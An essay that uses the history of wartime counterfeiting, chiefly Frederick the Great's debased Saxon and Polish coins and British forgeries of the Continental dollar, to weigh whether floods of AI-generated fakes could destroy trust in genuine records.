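# Counterfeit money as a precedent for flooding public information with AI-generated fakes

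## Why compare fake money with fake records?

Counterfeiting is usually a private crime, but governments have also used false money as a weapon. States put debased or forged money into enemy territory during the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), the American Revolutionary War (1775–1783) and the French Revolution. Their motives ranged from profit to ruining the enemy's currency.

Some writers now fear that something similar could happen to public information. Artificial intelligence can quickly and cheaply generate or alter images, audio, video and text, together called synthetic media. A hostile government or group could use it for flooding, which means releasing so many items that people cannot check them or find the genuine ones. These writers fear that people would then stop trusting genuine records as well as false ones. A record here means any recording, document or report used as evidence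 that something happened.

### The argument in four premises

The comparison between money and records works as an argument with separate steps:

1. People accept money, and believe records, without checking each item.
2. An enemy can exploit this habit by adding fakes.
3. When there are enough fakes, people begin to doubt the genuine items too.
4. The enemy gains from that doubt.

Any of the four could hold for money and fail for records. The first is well established for money. In *Money and trust*, the economists Schnabel and Shin (2018) describe money as a social convention in which one party accepts payment because it expects others to do the same. A shopkeeper does not need to know how much silver a coin contains if the miller will take it. Readers seldom plan to pass on a news photograph at a fixed value. They believe it instead because checking it would take more time than most of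 them have. In both cases the habit of accepting without checking has limits. During the German monetary crisis of 1619–1623, people sorted good coins from bad, a practice that partly gave the crisis its name, the *Kipper- und Wipperzeit* or "clipping and culling times".

The second premise depends on how much labor, material and risk a fake requires. A forger of banknotes needs an engraver, suitable paper and people willing to carry the notes across enemy lines at the risk of being hanged. A maker of synthetic media needs none of these, but still has to get people to look at the fakes.

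The third premise is the hardest to establish, and the German crisis shows why. Mints still struck the Reichstaler, a large silver coin, at nearly full weight, but they were putting less and less silver into the Kreuzer, a small coin. Schnabel and Shin report that the price of a Reichstaler rose from 68 to 84 Kreuzer between 1582 and 1609. People could tell the two coins apart, so they gave more Kreuzer for each Reichstaler. By the early 1620s many new coins were almost entirely copper, and craftsmen and farmers were refusing to accept them for their goods. Bad money lowers the value of good money mainly where people cannot tell them apart. In the worst case, which economists call adverse selection, buyers pay only an average price, so owners of good items withdraw them from the market.

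As for the fourth premise, doubt can hurt the party that spreads it. An occupying army that collects taxes in the local currency loses revenue if that currency collapses, and if a government fills a news channel with fakes, people may stop believing its own announcements there.

### Debasement, counterfeiting and over-issue

Money can lose its value because of its own issuer or because of an outsider. Imperial rules in Germany required mints to strike 110 Groschen, a small coin, from one Mark (about 234 grams) of silver. In 1617 the Duke of Braunschweig-Wolfenbüttel ordered 210 Groschen from the same weight, and by 1621 the number had reached 330, which left each coin with a third of the silver it should have held. Issuing coins with less precious metal than their face value promises is called debasement. At 210 coins to the Mark, the duke had 100 more Groschen to spend than the rules allowed,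 less the cost of striking them, for as long as people took them at face value. Economists call such a gain seigniorage, the profit from making money that costs less to produce than it buys.

Suppose a man copies the duke's stamp and strikes his own Groschen. He is counterfeiting, which means making money that is falsely presented as the official issuer's. The seigniorage goes to him instead of the duke. His coins may contain less silver than the duke's, or just as much.

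Paper money contains no silver to remove, but a government can over-issue it by printing more genuine notes than it can redeem or than the public will hold at face value. John Adams, the American diplomat and later president, argued in a passage from the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 9* that a society needs a certain sum of money to carry on its trade, and that paper issued up to that sum keeps its value. If more is issued, he argued, all the paper together is still worth only that sum. If trade needs ten million dollars and the government prints forty million, then by Adams's rule the forty million will buy what ten million bought before, and each dollar loses three quarters of its value. This loss is called depreciation, a fall in what a unit of money will buy or in its price in specie (gold or silver coin).

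An issuer debases or over-issues its own money, while an outsider counterfeits it. An outsider can also combine counterfeiting with debasement, as Prussia did in the Seven Years' War when it struck underweight coins under a foreign stamp. Evidence about a wartime counterfeiting campaign is hard to interpret because a government at war often prints too much money while its enemy is forging it, and both raise prices.

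Benjamin Franklin wrote that Britain's counterfeits of American paper money helped lower the value of the whole currency, both through "the vast additional quantity" and through "the uncertainty in distinguishing the true from the false" (reprinted in Hatfield 2015, *Faking It*).

Forgeries lower the value of money by adding to its quantity, even if nobody detects them. If forgers add ten million dollars to a circulation of a hundred million, the most that trade can absorb, Adams's rule implies that every dollar loses about 9 percent of its value. The uncertainty that forgeries cause begins only when people hear about them. It then depends less on the actual number of false notes than on how many false notes people think there are and how easily they can test one. A few widely rumoured forgeries could therefore do more harm than a large issue that nobody noticed.

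Counterfeit money can devalue genuine money by adding to the supply and by making people distrust it. The distrust carries over to records more readily than the effect of quantity. A genuine photograph of a burning building proves less to a viewer who has learned that such pictures are easy to fake. Uploading a million other pictures may make the photograph harder to find, but it doesn't by itself make the photograph weaker evidence.

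Franklin's account is better evidence that the two mechanisms existed than of how large their effects were. He wrote it after the war, in an essay explaining why Americans had not paid their debts to British merchants, and blaming British forgery helped his case. During the war, he had attributed the same depreciation to the quantity of notes Congress had printed, without mentioning forgers.

### Money as a form of memory

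*Money is Memory* (1996), by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota, gives the comparison between money and records a firmer basis than metaphor. The paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998, considers economies in which people cannot commit to keeping promises, so nobody will hand over goods today in exchange for a promise of repayment. It then compares two devices that might make exchange possible anyway.

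Kocherlakota compared money with memory. He defined money as an object in fixed supply that nobody consumes or uses in production. In an economy with memory, each person knows the full history of everyone they have had direct or indirect contact with. Kocherlakota proved that people can use memory to achieve any distribution of goods that they can achieve with money. The reverse is true in only some of these economies. He concluded that money is technologically equivalent to a primitive form of memory.

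For example, a village baker might give bread to a carpenter who has nothing she wants. If everyone in the district knows what everyone else has done, the shoemaker can see that she has contributed and give her shoes without a coin. Strangers lack that knowledge, so the carpenter pays her a coin instead. When she offers it to the shoemaker, it stands in for the missing history, as a sign that she once gave something up. Bitcoin, a digital currency, comes close to replacing the coin with a shared record. *UTXO in Digital Currencies* (2021) points out that Bitcoin's ledger fits Kocherlakota's definition of memory because it lists every confirmed transaction and all participants can read it.

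On this view, a counterfeiter steals and also adds a false entry to a public record, because his coin represents a contribution that nobody made. Counterfeiting violates the theorem's assumption that the money supply is fixed, so the proof can't be used to determine how much damage he does.

A later paper, *Money versus memory*, examines a more limited kind of memory, which covers a trader's own past but not that of his former partners. Even when this memory goes back only a very short way, traders can sometimes reach the best possible outcome without money. But according to Schnabel and Shin, economists including V. Bhaskar have found that Kocherlakota's equivalence can fail under small departures from the assumption that everyone shares knowledge of the whole history, even if keeping the record costs nothing.

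The thesis classes money as a kind of record, but it also leaves open whether a photograph or a court filing loses its value the way a banknote does. A coin carries almost no detail and does not show who gave what to whom, or when, and good coins are interchangeable. A recording of a particular event, by contrast, has content that a viewer can test against other evidence.

### Dennett's "counterfeit people" and the replies

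The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the comparison to AI in his 2023 *Atlantic* essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People." He argued that societies have always treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime because it undermines the trust they depend on. AI now allows anyone to make counterfeit people, meaning programs that pass for human beings online.

Dennett thought that such programs would succeed because people assume that almost anything that talks sensibly has beliefs and desires. People understand one another by making the same assumption, a habit that Dennett studied for decades and called the intentional stance. Even experts find it hard to resist. Whoever controls the programs could therefore direct people's attention and play on their fears until voters either adopted opinions that suited the owners or stopped paying attention altogether. Dennett believed that democracy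 would not survive this, because it depends on the informed consent of the governed.

In extracts reprinted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, Dennett came close to the third premise when he wrote that the harm to human trust would be enormous even if people learned reliable ways to expose counterfeit people. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, he cited the "limited but impressive" success of efforts to control counterfeit currency and proposed hidden marks like those on modern banknotes, with severe penalties for removing them. He was writing about fake conversation partners, which are not records, but the two problems overlap when a thousand invented people all testify to the same invented event.

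The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had read the essay in draft, doubted its history in *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023). He replied that it is not obvious that counterfeit money harmed society. It harmed the sovereign, who needed to control the currency in which he paid his servants and collected his taxes. But in many periods, Schliesser argued, counterfeit coins even helped trade, because gold and silver coins were scarce. He also warned that fear of deception can lead to excessive precautions, which can themselves damage trust.

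In a comment below the article, a reader named Tim Worstall refined the point. He argued that base-metal coins destroy confidence in the coinage, whereas coins of proper metal from an unauthorised mint only deprive the king of revenue.

John Danaher, a philosopher who writes on law and technology, based his criticism on that distinction. He first tried to state Dennett's case as an analogy: counterfeiting money deserves severe punishment because it undermines trust, counterfeit people are like counterfeit money in the important respects, and so making them deserves severe punishment too. He found that this does not capture the essay, because Dennett writes about trust when he discusses money and about freedom and civilisation when he discusses people. Danaher's fuller reconstruction rests entirely on the threat to democracy and freedom, and its premises do not mention money.

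Danaher argued that counterfeits did not always undermine social trust, and that rulers often punished counterfeiters for threatening their power. The same rulers debased their own coins when they needed money for a war. He suspected a similar motive behind the alarm about AI. Several studies had found that generative AI raised the productivity of less skilled workers most, which would erode the advantage of highly educated people, the people who write essays about its dangers. He offered this as speculation and granted that it did not refute Dennett's fears of manipulation.

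The suggestion about motives has little bearing on whether flooding would work, since a self-interested warning can still be correct. The historical objection is stronger, though more so against Dennett than against the wartime cases. A wartime enemy wants to harm the sovereign, and forged notes do that if they leave the government unable to pay its soldiers, whatever their effect on trust between neighbours. Public information has no single issuer that depends on income from issuing it, so fakes can damage it only through what people believe or doubt.

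### What a faker may want

A person who makes a fake may want others to believe it, may want to profit from it, or may want to make people distrust everything of its kind. Someone who forges an order to a garrison fails if the commander detects the forgery. A counterfeiter seeking profit needs his note to pass only once, because whoever holds it when the fraud is discovered bears the loss. Someone who wants to create general distrust benefits from discovery, so his fakes can be poor and he may even want to publicise them. Once people are distrustful, politicians and others with something to hide can dismiss genuine evidence as false, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend.

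One campaign can serve several of these aims at once. Franklin thought the British had profited by acquiring a great deal of American property with their false notes. Adams, in a 1777 letter that Hatfield quotes, believed they were circulating counterfeits to destroy the currency's credit. That April, a New York newspaper carried an advertisement for travellers willing to take "any number of counterfeit notes" into the other colonies. A forger interested only in profit would have had little reason to advertise.

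The most explicit statement of the counterfeiting's purpose is a letter of January 1780 under the name of Henry Clinton, the British commander in America. Its writer complains that the American currency has survived every attempt on it, including the "arts of counterfeiting", and promises to continue because such methods at least "embarrass Government". But the letter became public through the American side, when the *Pennsylvania Journal* printed it that April after a privateer had reportedly captured it at sea. At the time, Congress had much to gain from blaming Britain for the state of its money.

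## What did Frederick the Great do to Polish and Saxon coinage?

Frederick the Great of Prussia fought the Seven Years' War against Austria, France and Russia with few ways to borrow money. His kingdom had no bond market or central bank, as Quinn and Roberds (2023) note in *Prussia's Debasement during the Seven Years War*. It did have mints, and in 1756 his army occupied Saxony, whose elector, Augustus III, was also king of Poland. Over the next six years, Frederick's contractors struck millions of coins in Augustus's name, with less and less silver in them.

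### Leased mints and secret copies

Frederick wanted a large profit from minting coins (seigniorage) even in peacetime. According to *Das Preußische Münzwesen im 18. Jahrhundert* (Schrötter and Schmoller, 1910), a history based on the Prussian mint files, he noticed that the mints he had leased to private contractors were doing better than those his officials ran. By the end of 1755 he had leased them all. The contractors supplied the metal and promised the king a fixed sum. Royal mint directors remained responsible for the silver content, so a contractor could not easily reduce it without permission.

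The contractors were Jewish merchants from Berlin. Veitel Ephraim, the court jeweller, competed for the leases with Herz Moses Gumperts, Moses Isaac and Daniel Itzig. When Gumperts died in late 1758, Ephraim went into partnership with Isaac and Itzig, and the three took over every mint under Prussian control.

Prussia began counterfeiting Polish money before the Seven Years' War. The Saxon mint in Leipzig struck the tympf, a silver coin that merchants used in Poland, and sent it there across Prussian territory. Frederick banned this traffic in 1755, but his own merchants still needed the coins. That November he ordered two of his mints to copy them, which kept the merchants supplied and gave him the minting profit that would have gone to Saxony. When a Königsberg firm asked to take 100,000 thalers' worth to Riga, the contractors offered to pretend the coins came from Leipzig.

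Saxon officials reported that the forgers had also imitated the Leipzig mint's seals on the sacks and a Saxon official's handwriting on the accompanying slips. The secret lasted about a year. In October 1756 Frege, the banker who ran the Leipzig mint, presented two coins that bore its stamp but had not been made there.

### Saxon dies in Prussian hands

By then Prussian troops were in Leipzig. In November they forced Frege to give up the mint and its dies, the engraved stamps that press the design into a coin. Ephraim and his sons offered the king 200,000 thalers for the right to strike a million thalers' worth of coins containing less silver. They also asked him to send a mint director from Breslau, so that nobody would suspect that the mint had been leased.

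From January 1757 they struck the 8-groschen piece, worth a third of a thaler, with Saxon dies dated 1753. Schrötter and Schmoller think that Prussia, as the occupying power, could lawfully have kept striking Saxon coins of the proper quality. They condemn the secret reduction in quality because it was meant to deceive the population.

The same soon happened at the Dresden mint. Extracts from its Prussian account books survive because enemy forces captured the books with the city in 1759. They show that in the fifteen and a half months to the end of May 1759, the mint struck about 8.1 million thalers and paid 2.4 million of that, or 30 percent, in seigniorage. About a quarter of the output carried the stamp of Anhalt-Bernburg, a small principality. The 1753 piece became the standard coin of the war. Six mints copied it by the million between 1757 and 1762, according to *Preußen*, a catalogue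 entry from the Münzkabinett, Berlin's coin museum.

### The profit on an 8-groschen piece

Prussian officials measured a coin's quality by how many thalers they struck from one mark of pure silver, so a higher number meant less silver in each coin. The figures in Schrötter and Schmoller show how far the standard fell.

| Period | Coins | Thalers per mark of silver | Silver per thaler (pre-war = 100) |
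|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Prussian silver coins | 14 | 100 |
| 1757 | Saxon 8-groschen pieces from Leipzig | 18 to 19 | 78 to 74 |
| 1759 | Prussian, Saxon and Polish coins | 19¾ | 71 |
| 1760 | Coins with Saxon, Polish or other foreign stamps | 30 | 47 |
| 1761 | Tympfs | 40 | 35 |

At 14 thalers to the mark of silver, an 8-groschen piece contained about 5.6 grams of silver. At 30 thalers, a mark made 90 pieces, each containing 2.6 grams. The contractors had been paying 19 thalers for a mark of silver, and they owed the king 7 thalers on every mark they coined. A thaler was worth 24 groschen, so the silver in each piece cost them about 5.1 groschen and the king's share was 1.9. That left 1 groschen for copper, labour, transport and profit.

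This margin did not last. In August 1760, seven months after the king had agreed to the 30-thaler standard, the contractors told him that silver now cost 28 thalers a mark. At that price, the metal in each coin cost about 7.5 groschen, and after paying the king's share they lost 1.3 groschen per coin. They were bargaining over their next contract and had reason to exaggerate, but a rise was to be expected, because people who sold silver for debased coins asked for more of them. Once prices had caught up, the king could keep his income only by debasing again, and for 1761 he allowed the contractors to strike tympfs at 40 thalers to the mark.

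Much of the silver came from Amsterdam, where the contractors bought it on credit. Merchants there commonly borrowed through bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay a sum on a later date. Schnabel and Shin (2004) explain in *Liquidity and Contagion* that a well-known Amsterdam banker signed the bill, becoming liable for it, and the borrower then sold it for cash. The borrower had to send the banker the money before the bill fell due, and often raised it by selling another bill.

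The contractors also needed gold to obtain silver cheaply. They bought the gold in eastern Europe with light coins. Ephraim and Itzig boasted in 1761 that they had drawn more than 50 million thalers in gold out of Poland, Russia and Hungary this way, but Schrötter and Schmoller could not confirm this figure. The army's suppliers spent the tympfs on Polish grain. In 1758 demand for these coins was so strong that they sold for 5 percent above face value.

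### How much of the war did the coins pay for?

Seigniorage covered about one third of Frederick's spending in the war, according to *Premodern Debasement* (Volckart, 2017), a London School of Economics working paper. The figure comes from the historian Reinhold Koser, who published it in 1900.

The yearly receipts in Schrötter and Schmoller point to a lower share. The mints brought in about 3 million thalers in 1758, 6.5 million in 1759, 9 million in 1760 and 6 million in 1761. The army needed about 25 million a year, according to a budget that seems to date from 1761. If the other three years cost as much, seigniorage paid for roughly a quarter of the army's costs over the four years.

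The gap could come from how the British gold is counted. Britain paid Frederick an annual subsidy, which in 1758 came as gold and silver worth about 4 million thalers. His mints added copper, and by 1761 they were making 10.7 million thalers from one year's payment, in "gold" coins that were less than a third gold. If each subsidy was worth about 4 million, the added copper produced a gain of about 12 million thalers over the four years. The share rises from a quarter to a little over a third if that gain is counted as seigniorage rather than as British aid.

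Two other problems affect any estimate. The contractors paid much of what they owed in the debased coins, so a thaler of revenue in 1761 bought less than one in 1757. Many of the mint files are also missing. Koser put the seigniorage from the Saxon mints in 1758 at 400,000 thalers, but the captured Dresden books show that the Dresden mint alone yielded more than a million.

### Bans, bribes and returning coins

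Volckart explains that people accept debased coins either because they cannot measure the silver or because they cannot refuse payment from their superiors. A money changer with a touchstone could judge a coin's purity to within 2 or 3 percent, but few peasants or soldiers had the tools or the skill. Saxon coins struck at 19¾ thalers to the mark and those struck at 30 both carried the false date 1753, so the public could not tell them apart.

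Governments could test coins, and several acted against the Saxon ones. The contractors complained that by 1760 Hanover, Brunswick and Cassel were imprisoning people in fortresses for dealing in them. Frederick's tax offices also refused the coins, although his subjects could still use them in trade.

Russia supplied a better coinage. Its army had occupied East Prussia in 1758, and Empress Elizabeth wanted the province's economy to function because she hoped to exchange the territory for Polish land. CoinsWeekly's *The Russians in Koenigsberg* describes how the Russians struck coins of pre-war quality there from 1759 and banned the war money by decree. The new coins became so popular that Berlin copied them with much less silver. Anyone who read the inscription carefully could spot the copies, because the empress's title ended in RUSSIA or RUSSIAE instead of RUSS.

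In August 1761 the Polish crown treasurer, Theodor Wessel, cut the official value of the Prussian-made tympfs from 38 Polish groschen to 15. Prussia had gone from striking about 16 thalers' worth of these coins from a mark of silver to striking 40, so a tympf now held about 40 percent of its former silver, and Wessel's new value was 39 percent of the old one. His officials had identified ten varieties of the bad coin and sent impressions of them to customs posts and courts. Once an authority had tested the coins and published the results, the fakes lost most of their value, but the better coins lost little, with Russian tympfs still valued at 35 groschen and those of Danzig at 33.

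An agent of Wessel's wrote to Breslau that the treasurer would restore the tympf's value for a bribe of 8,000 ducats at once and more later, and Frederick's contractors paid. The whole affair cost them about 100,000 thalers. Polish nobles were also protesting, because the cut had come only after millions of the coins had entered the country. In October Wessel raised one common type to just over 25 groschen. Meanwhile, Frederick ordered his mints to work day and night copying the Russian and Danzig tympfs, which Poles still trusted. The contractors feared that the Russians would take revenge on them, but Frederick dismissed this as frivolous.

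After Wessel's edict, large numbers of the debased tympfs flowed back into the Prussian province of Silesia, where dealers took them only at a discount of 8 to 10 percent, even against other debased Saxon coins. Frederick's officials told tax offices to refuse them and merchants to charge Polish customers more.

Prussia also had imitators. Mints in Mecklenburg, Plön and other small territories were making coins that the contractors described as 30 to 40 percent worse than their own. These mints were also driving up the price of silver. Prussia closed the mint at Schwerin by force, but the Prussian war treasury had already taken in 600,000 thalers of bad foreign coin.

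### Was it an attack on trust?

The orders that Schrötter and Schmoller quote mostly concern how much seigniorage Frederick would receive and how soon. When the contractors protested in 1760 that they were losing money on every coin, he replied that he needed the money and that his officials must reach an agreement. In 1757 he approved a plan to strike Austrian coins for his army in Bohemia. The contractors had offered 200,000 thalers for the privilege, and he asked for 350,000. His minister supported the plan because soldiers could buy more cheaply with coins that the Bohemians knew. The plan lapsed when Frederick lost the battle of Kolin and had to retreat.

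Frederick was willing to let his enemies bear the loss. He treated the Leipzig mint as foreign, and its coins were not valid in Prussia. Saxon officials reported in 1760 that the worst pieces, with the Bernburg stamp, were meant for Saxony and the better ones for Brandenburg. This amounted to a tax on occupied and neighbouring territory, and Schrötter and Schmoller call the Saxon seigniorage an indirect tax.

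Frederick needed people to keep trusting the coins. He demanded clean, well-made copies because crude ones had caused an outcry, and his side paid to have Wessel's edict reversed, though a ruler who wanted to destroy Polish trust in money would have welcomed it. The case shows that a state can flood a neighbour with false money for years and profit from it, but it is a weak precedent for a campaign meant to create distrust.

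### Good money and the crisis of 1763

Frederick regarded the debasement as an emergency measure and said he could die in peace once he had repaired the coinage and paid off the war debts. He made peace in February 1763. An ordinance that May ended the war coins' status as money and set a temporary standard of 19¾ thalers to the mark, and in 1764 he returned to roughly the pre-war standard. The contractors who had debased the coinage also restored it, again with credit from Amsterdam. Holders of war coins bore the loss because they received only the value of the metal, according to *A Prussian king and his money*, a leaflet from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

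*Responding to a Shadow Banking Crisis* (Quinn and Roberds, 2012) traces how the reform helped bring on a financial crisis. The nominal value of war coins fell by half, and merchants who held them sent them abroad to be melted. Many went to Hamburg, whose public bank accepted silver bars as deposits until the inflow alarmed it. The silver then went to Amsterdam, where the public bank accepted only coin. At the end of May, an Amsterdam merchant wrote that nobody could sell the bars arriving from Germany and that money was extremely scarce.

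The de Neufville brothers' bank was badly placed for this because it had grown rapidly during the war by signing other people's bills. It had expected a contract to supply silver for the new Prussian coinage, but never got it. At the end of July it stopped payment with debts of 9.6 million florins and capital of only 413,000. Because everyone who had signed a bill was liable for it, the failure spread to Hamburg within two weeks and later to Berlin.

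The recoinage was only one cause. Grain prices in Berlin fell by more than 75 percent between May and August, and de Neufville had joined in buying a million guilders' worth of grain from the departing Russian army. Schnabel and Shin put most weight on debt, because firms that could no longer renew their loans sold goods in a hurry, which lowered prices and weakened other firms.

People no longer trusted bankers' promises, and good coin was in great demand. On 6 August it cost more than deposits at the Bank of Amsterdam, which normally sold at a premium. The Bank began accepting silver bars as security, which Quinn and Roberds conclude probably saved at least two other large firms.

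### Why "Ephraimiten"?

The public called the coins Ephraimiten, after Veitel Ephraim, Frederick's Jewish contractor. A contemporary rhyme described them as "Frederick on the outside, Ephraim on the inside", associating the king with the handsome surface and Ephraim with the bad metal. Frederick had approved the lower standards, pressed for higher payments and ordered the copying of foreign coins, but the Bundesbank, in its leaflet, still holds Ephraim responsible for the debasement and the fraud.

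The contractors were willing partners who proposed several of the schemes and grew rich from them. They also depended on the king for their legal status. In 1761 Ephraim and Itzig asked for the rights of Christian bankers as a condition of paying him 5 million thalers, and he agreed.

Schnee, in *Die Hoffinanziers Friedrichs des Großen*, rejects the view that the king alone instigated the fraud and argues that the contractors repeatedly led him into it. His judgement calls for caution because he had published a study of Prussia's "mint Jews" in Nazi Germany in 1944. He also repeats a story, which may not be true, that casts Frederick as the victim of the debasement he ordered. In it, Ephraim shows the king his rebuilt mansion and hopes that it lacks nothing, and the king replies that it lacks only a gallows, because Ephraim has cheated him abominably.

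Later reference works added their own errors. The entry *Ephraimiten* in Frey's Dictionary (1916) merges the two contractors into one man, "Itzig Ephraim", and says that Frederick issued the coins from 1753 to 1756. Those are the years on the captured dies, which Ephraim began using only in January 1757.

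## Did British counterfeiting ruin the Continental dollar?

Frederick's coins were useful to him only while people accepted them. The British in North America, by contrast, would have lost very little if the Continental dollar, the rebel Congress's paper money, had become worthless. Their army could usually pay farmers in gold or silver, and its commander, General William Howe, banned the notes from the territory he held.

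Ruining the Continental dollar would have deprived Congress of its main source of funds. Congress could not levy taxes itself, and Grubb (2011) calculates in *The Continental Dollar* that it covered 77 percent of its spending between 1775 and 1779 by issuing notes. By 1781 those notes were almost worthless, and many Americans blamed British forgers.

### Presses, paper and couriers

Counterfeit Continental notes appeared almost as soon as Congress issued the first genuine ones in 1775. Many came from New York, which the British occupied the following year. The historian Smoak points out in *A Counterfeit Advertisement for Counterfeit Currency* that the city was a perfect base because British officials had little incentive to prosecute forgers of rebel money.

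In the best-known story, the British printed counterfeits aboard a warship. *Currency Warfare* (Crespo, 2019), a political science dissertation, relies on a 1956 history of colonial counterfeiting for the claim that forgers on HMS Phoenix began copying the thirty-dollar note in January 1776. Wikipedia's *HMS Phoenix (1759)* identifies the forgers as John and George Folliott and reports that the work continued until at least April 1777. Crespo also describes an operation on the Duchess of Gordon, where New York's royal governor, William Tryon, had his headquarters and supposedly oversaw the forging of Pennsylvania money in June 1776. Coin World's *How Continental Currency became worthless in the 1770s* (2014) dates Tryon's shipboard operation to the end of that year. Both ships may have had presses, or one story may have become two as it was retold.

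Forgers had trouble matching the genuine notes, which Congress printed cheaply on paper containing blue fibres and flakes of mica. Hatfield writes that the finer engraving of the fakes often gave them away. In May 1777 John Adams warned his wife Abigail about a false Continental note from New York, but thought it would "deceive none but fools" because the forger had printed it from a copper plate.

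Better materials would have solved that problem. On 9 August 1779 the American frigate Deane captured the Glencairn, a ship from Glasgow, and a man on board threw a box into the sea. The Americans recovered it before it sank and found printing type and paper containing silk and isinglass (mica). Hatfield writes of "massive amounts" of paper, but the American commander reported a single box addressed to someone in New York. According to a reader's comment below Hatfield's article, Robert Townsend, an American spy in the city, reported in November 1779 that the British had obtained paper matching Congress's.

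Deserters from the American army carried some of the notes back across the lines, a few hundred dollars at a time. A court martial sentenced one of them, David Gambell of the 8th Pennsylvania Regiment, to death. The Americans caught David Farnsworth and John Blair with about 10,000 dollars in counterfeits and later hanged both men. University at Albany's *David Farnsworth, CT, 1778 November 10* (2019) lists Farnsworth's offence as espionage. Congress also accused British soldiers captured at Saratoga in 1777 of buying supplies with false notes, a charge that Howe called "too illiberal to deserve a serious answer".

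Americans also counterfeited the currency, though the British were more organised, according to an American Numismatic Society post excerpted by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society. An indictment in the collections of the Massachusetts Historical Society charges a man with forging fifty New Hampshire notes of thirty shillings each, intending to "depreciate the currency" and destroy its use in the war. Seventy-five pounds in forged notes could hardly have done that, so the wording is better evidence of what prosecutors feared than of what the forger intended.

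### The advertisement and the Clinton letter

Historians who believe that British commanders ran the counterfeiting have relied heavily on the New York advertisement of April 1777 and the intercepted Clinton letter. The advertisement is probably a joke, and the letter is a forgery.

The advertisement, in the loyalist *New-York Gazette*, offered counterfeit notes "for the Price of the Paper per Ream". George Washington sent a copy to Congress within days, and newspapers in five states reprinted it. By 1778 American writers were describing this one notice as "weekly" and "repeated" advertisements. Hatfield and Crespo both accept the advertisement as genuine, and Crespo calls such open recruitment "rather sloppy".

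Smoak gives several reasons for thinking it a hoax. Buyers were to call between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. and ask for "Q.E.D.", the abbreviation that ends a mathematical proof. The same newspaper had printed a mock advertisement seeking Continental money the previous October. The price was also an insult, since it implied that Congress's notes were worth no more than blank paper. Smoak suggests that the writer may have been teasing American officials, who had begun to accuse Britain of sponsoring forgers. Her evidence is limited to the wording and what else the newspaper printed, but a hoax would explain the strange hours, since a dealer who could advertise in an occupied city had no need to do business in the middle of the night.

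The letter, dated 30 January 1780, is addressed to Lord George Germain, the British minister responsible for the American war. Hatfield takes it as proof that Clinton, Howe's successor, encouraged counterfeiting. But the Massachusetts Historical Society's editors, in their notes to John Adams's papers, call the letter a forgery.

The main clue that the letter was forged is its label, "Private, No. 15". When the *London Chronicle* reprinted the letter that spring, newspapers had recently published a genuine despatch from Clinton numbered 84 and dated 9 March, so a fifteenth despatch should have been more than two years old. The *Chronicle*'s editor added that Congress had almost certainly fabricated the letter. Adams, who had been sending copies around Europe, admitted in early July that it was a fraud. Someone had told him its author was "a General Howe, of General Washington's Army", probably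 Robert Howe of North Carolina.

The historian Jonathan Bayer returned to the letter in a 2025 paper, and *Remarkably susceptible to the spread of fake news* (Bell, 2025) reprints the abstract. Bayer found that every secondary source that discussed the letter had treated it as genuine, and that the letter had significantly influenced histories of the counterfeiting. The notes to Adams's papers are an exception, but later writers on counterfeiting overlooked them.

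Because the letter was forged, it also can't be used as evidence of how the British judged the campaign. Its remark that the currency "has not failed the Congress" would have been an admission of defeat if Clinton had written it, but it came from an American and was encouragement for readers at home. The remark was also untrue. Three weeks before the *Pennsylvania Packet* printed the letter on 8 April 1780, Congress had agreed to accept one silver dollar in place of forty paper ones.

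### Was it British policy?

The remaining evidence is weaker. Arthur Lee, an American representative in London, warned Samuel Adams that the British would try to lower the value of Congress's paper "by throwing in forged notes". He connected the plan with Benjamin Church, the Continental Army's director of hospitals, whom the Americans had caught sending information to the British in 1775. Lee said he had the news from "a ministerial authority". He trusted this informant, but his warning was a secondhand report of a plan, and he could not show that anyone had carried it out.

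In December 1777 Congress declared that Howe's "agents, emissaries and abettors" had forged and issued large sums. Crespo reads this as naming Howe as the authority behind the counterfeiting, but the declaration is an accusation by his enemies. Crespo concedes that little direct evidence survives from the British planners, and suggests that they avoided writing such things down or that their papers were lost. Either is possible, but the records would look the same if there had been no central plan.

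Even the Glencairn's box may have belonged to a private criminal. It is the best physical evidence of an organised supply, because it came from Britain and contained what a skilled forger needed. But the American commander wrote that he believed the man who threw it overboard was "the sole intender of the villainy".

Tryon is the official most closely connected to the forgeries. As governor of North Carolina before the war, he had struggled with counterfeiters and learned how much damage they could do. Crespo thinks this experience taught him to use counterfeiting against the rebels. The argument is plausible, but Tryon's understanding of counterfeiting does not show that London told him to do it. British authorities in New York almost certainly tolerated the forgers, and some officials probably helped them, but no surviving order shows that the authorities were following a government plan.

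### A dollar payable later

Most historians have treated the Continental dollar as paper money that lost its value because Congress printed too much of it. Grubb, an economist at the University of Delaware, argues that it was a bond that paid no interest and promised the holder a Spanish silver dollar at a later date.

In 1775, Congress set the dates for retiring its first two issues of notes. The states were to collect the first 3 million dollars' worth, mainly through taxes, and send them to be burned in four yearly instalments from November 1779 to November 1782. The next 3 million would follow from 1783 to 1786. A state that collected too few notes had to make up the difference in gold or silver coin, which Congress would use to pay anyone still holding notes.

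A promise of silver in ten years is worth less than silver today, because a person who has the silver now can lend it at interest. At 6 percent, a normal rate at the time, a dollar payable in *t* years is worth e^(−0.06*t*) dollars now. That is 74 cents for a dollar due in five years, 55 cents in ten and 30 cents in twenty. By this calculation, the first Continental notes were worth about 70 percent of their face value on the date printed on them. Some politicians understood this. In 1778 Roger Sherman, a member of Congress, explained the calculation to the governor of Connecticut and enclosed a table of compound interest.

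Congress set no due dates for the next eight issues. Grubb assumes that people expected the pattern to continue, with each issue falling due in the four years after the previous one. On that assumption, notes dated September 1778 would have fallen due between 1815 and 1818. Each new issue was worth less than the last, but after the states made all Continental notes legal tender at face value in 1777, holders had no reason to distinguish one issue from another. The average value of the notes therefore fell whenever Congress printed more.

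Grubb's figures allow a comparison between this calculated value and the value that a Philadelphia merchant's accounts imply.

| Year | New notes (millions of dollars) | Calculated value of $100 in notes, in silver dollars | Value in the merchant's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 6.0 | 64 (November) | no figure |
| 1776 | 18.9 | 42 (November) | no figure |
| 1777 | 13.0 | 30 (May) | 40 |
| 1778 | 63.5 | 21 (September) | 20 |
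| 1779 | 98.6 | 15 (January, on the old repayment pattern) | 10 |
| 1780 | none | no figure | 1.7 (March) |

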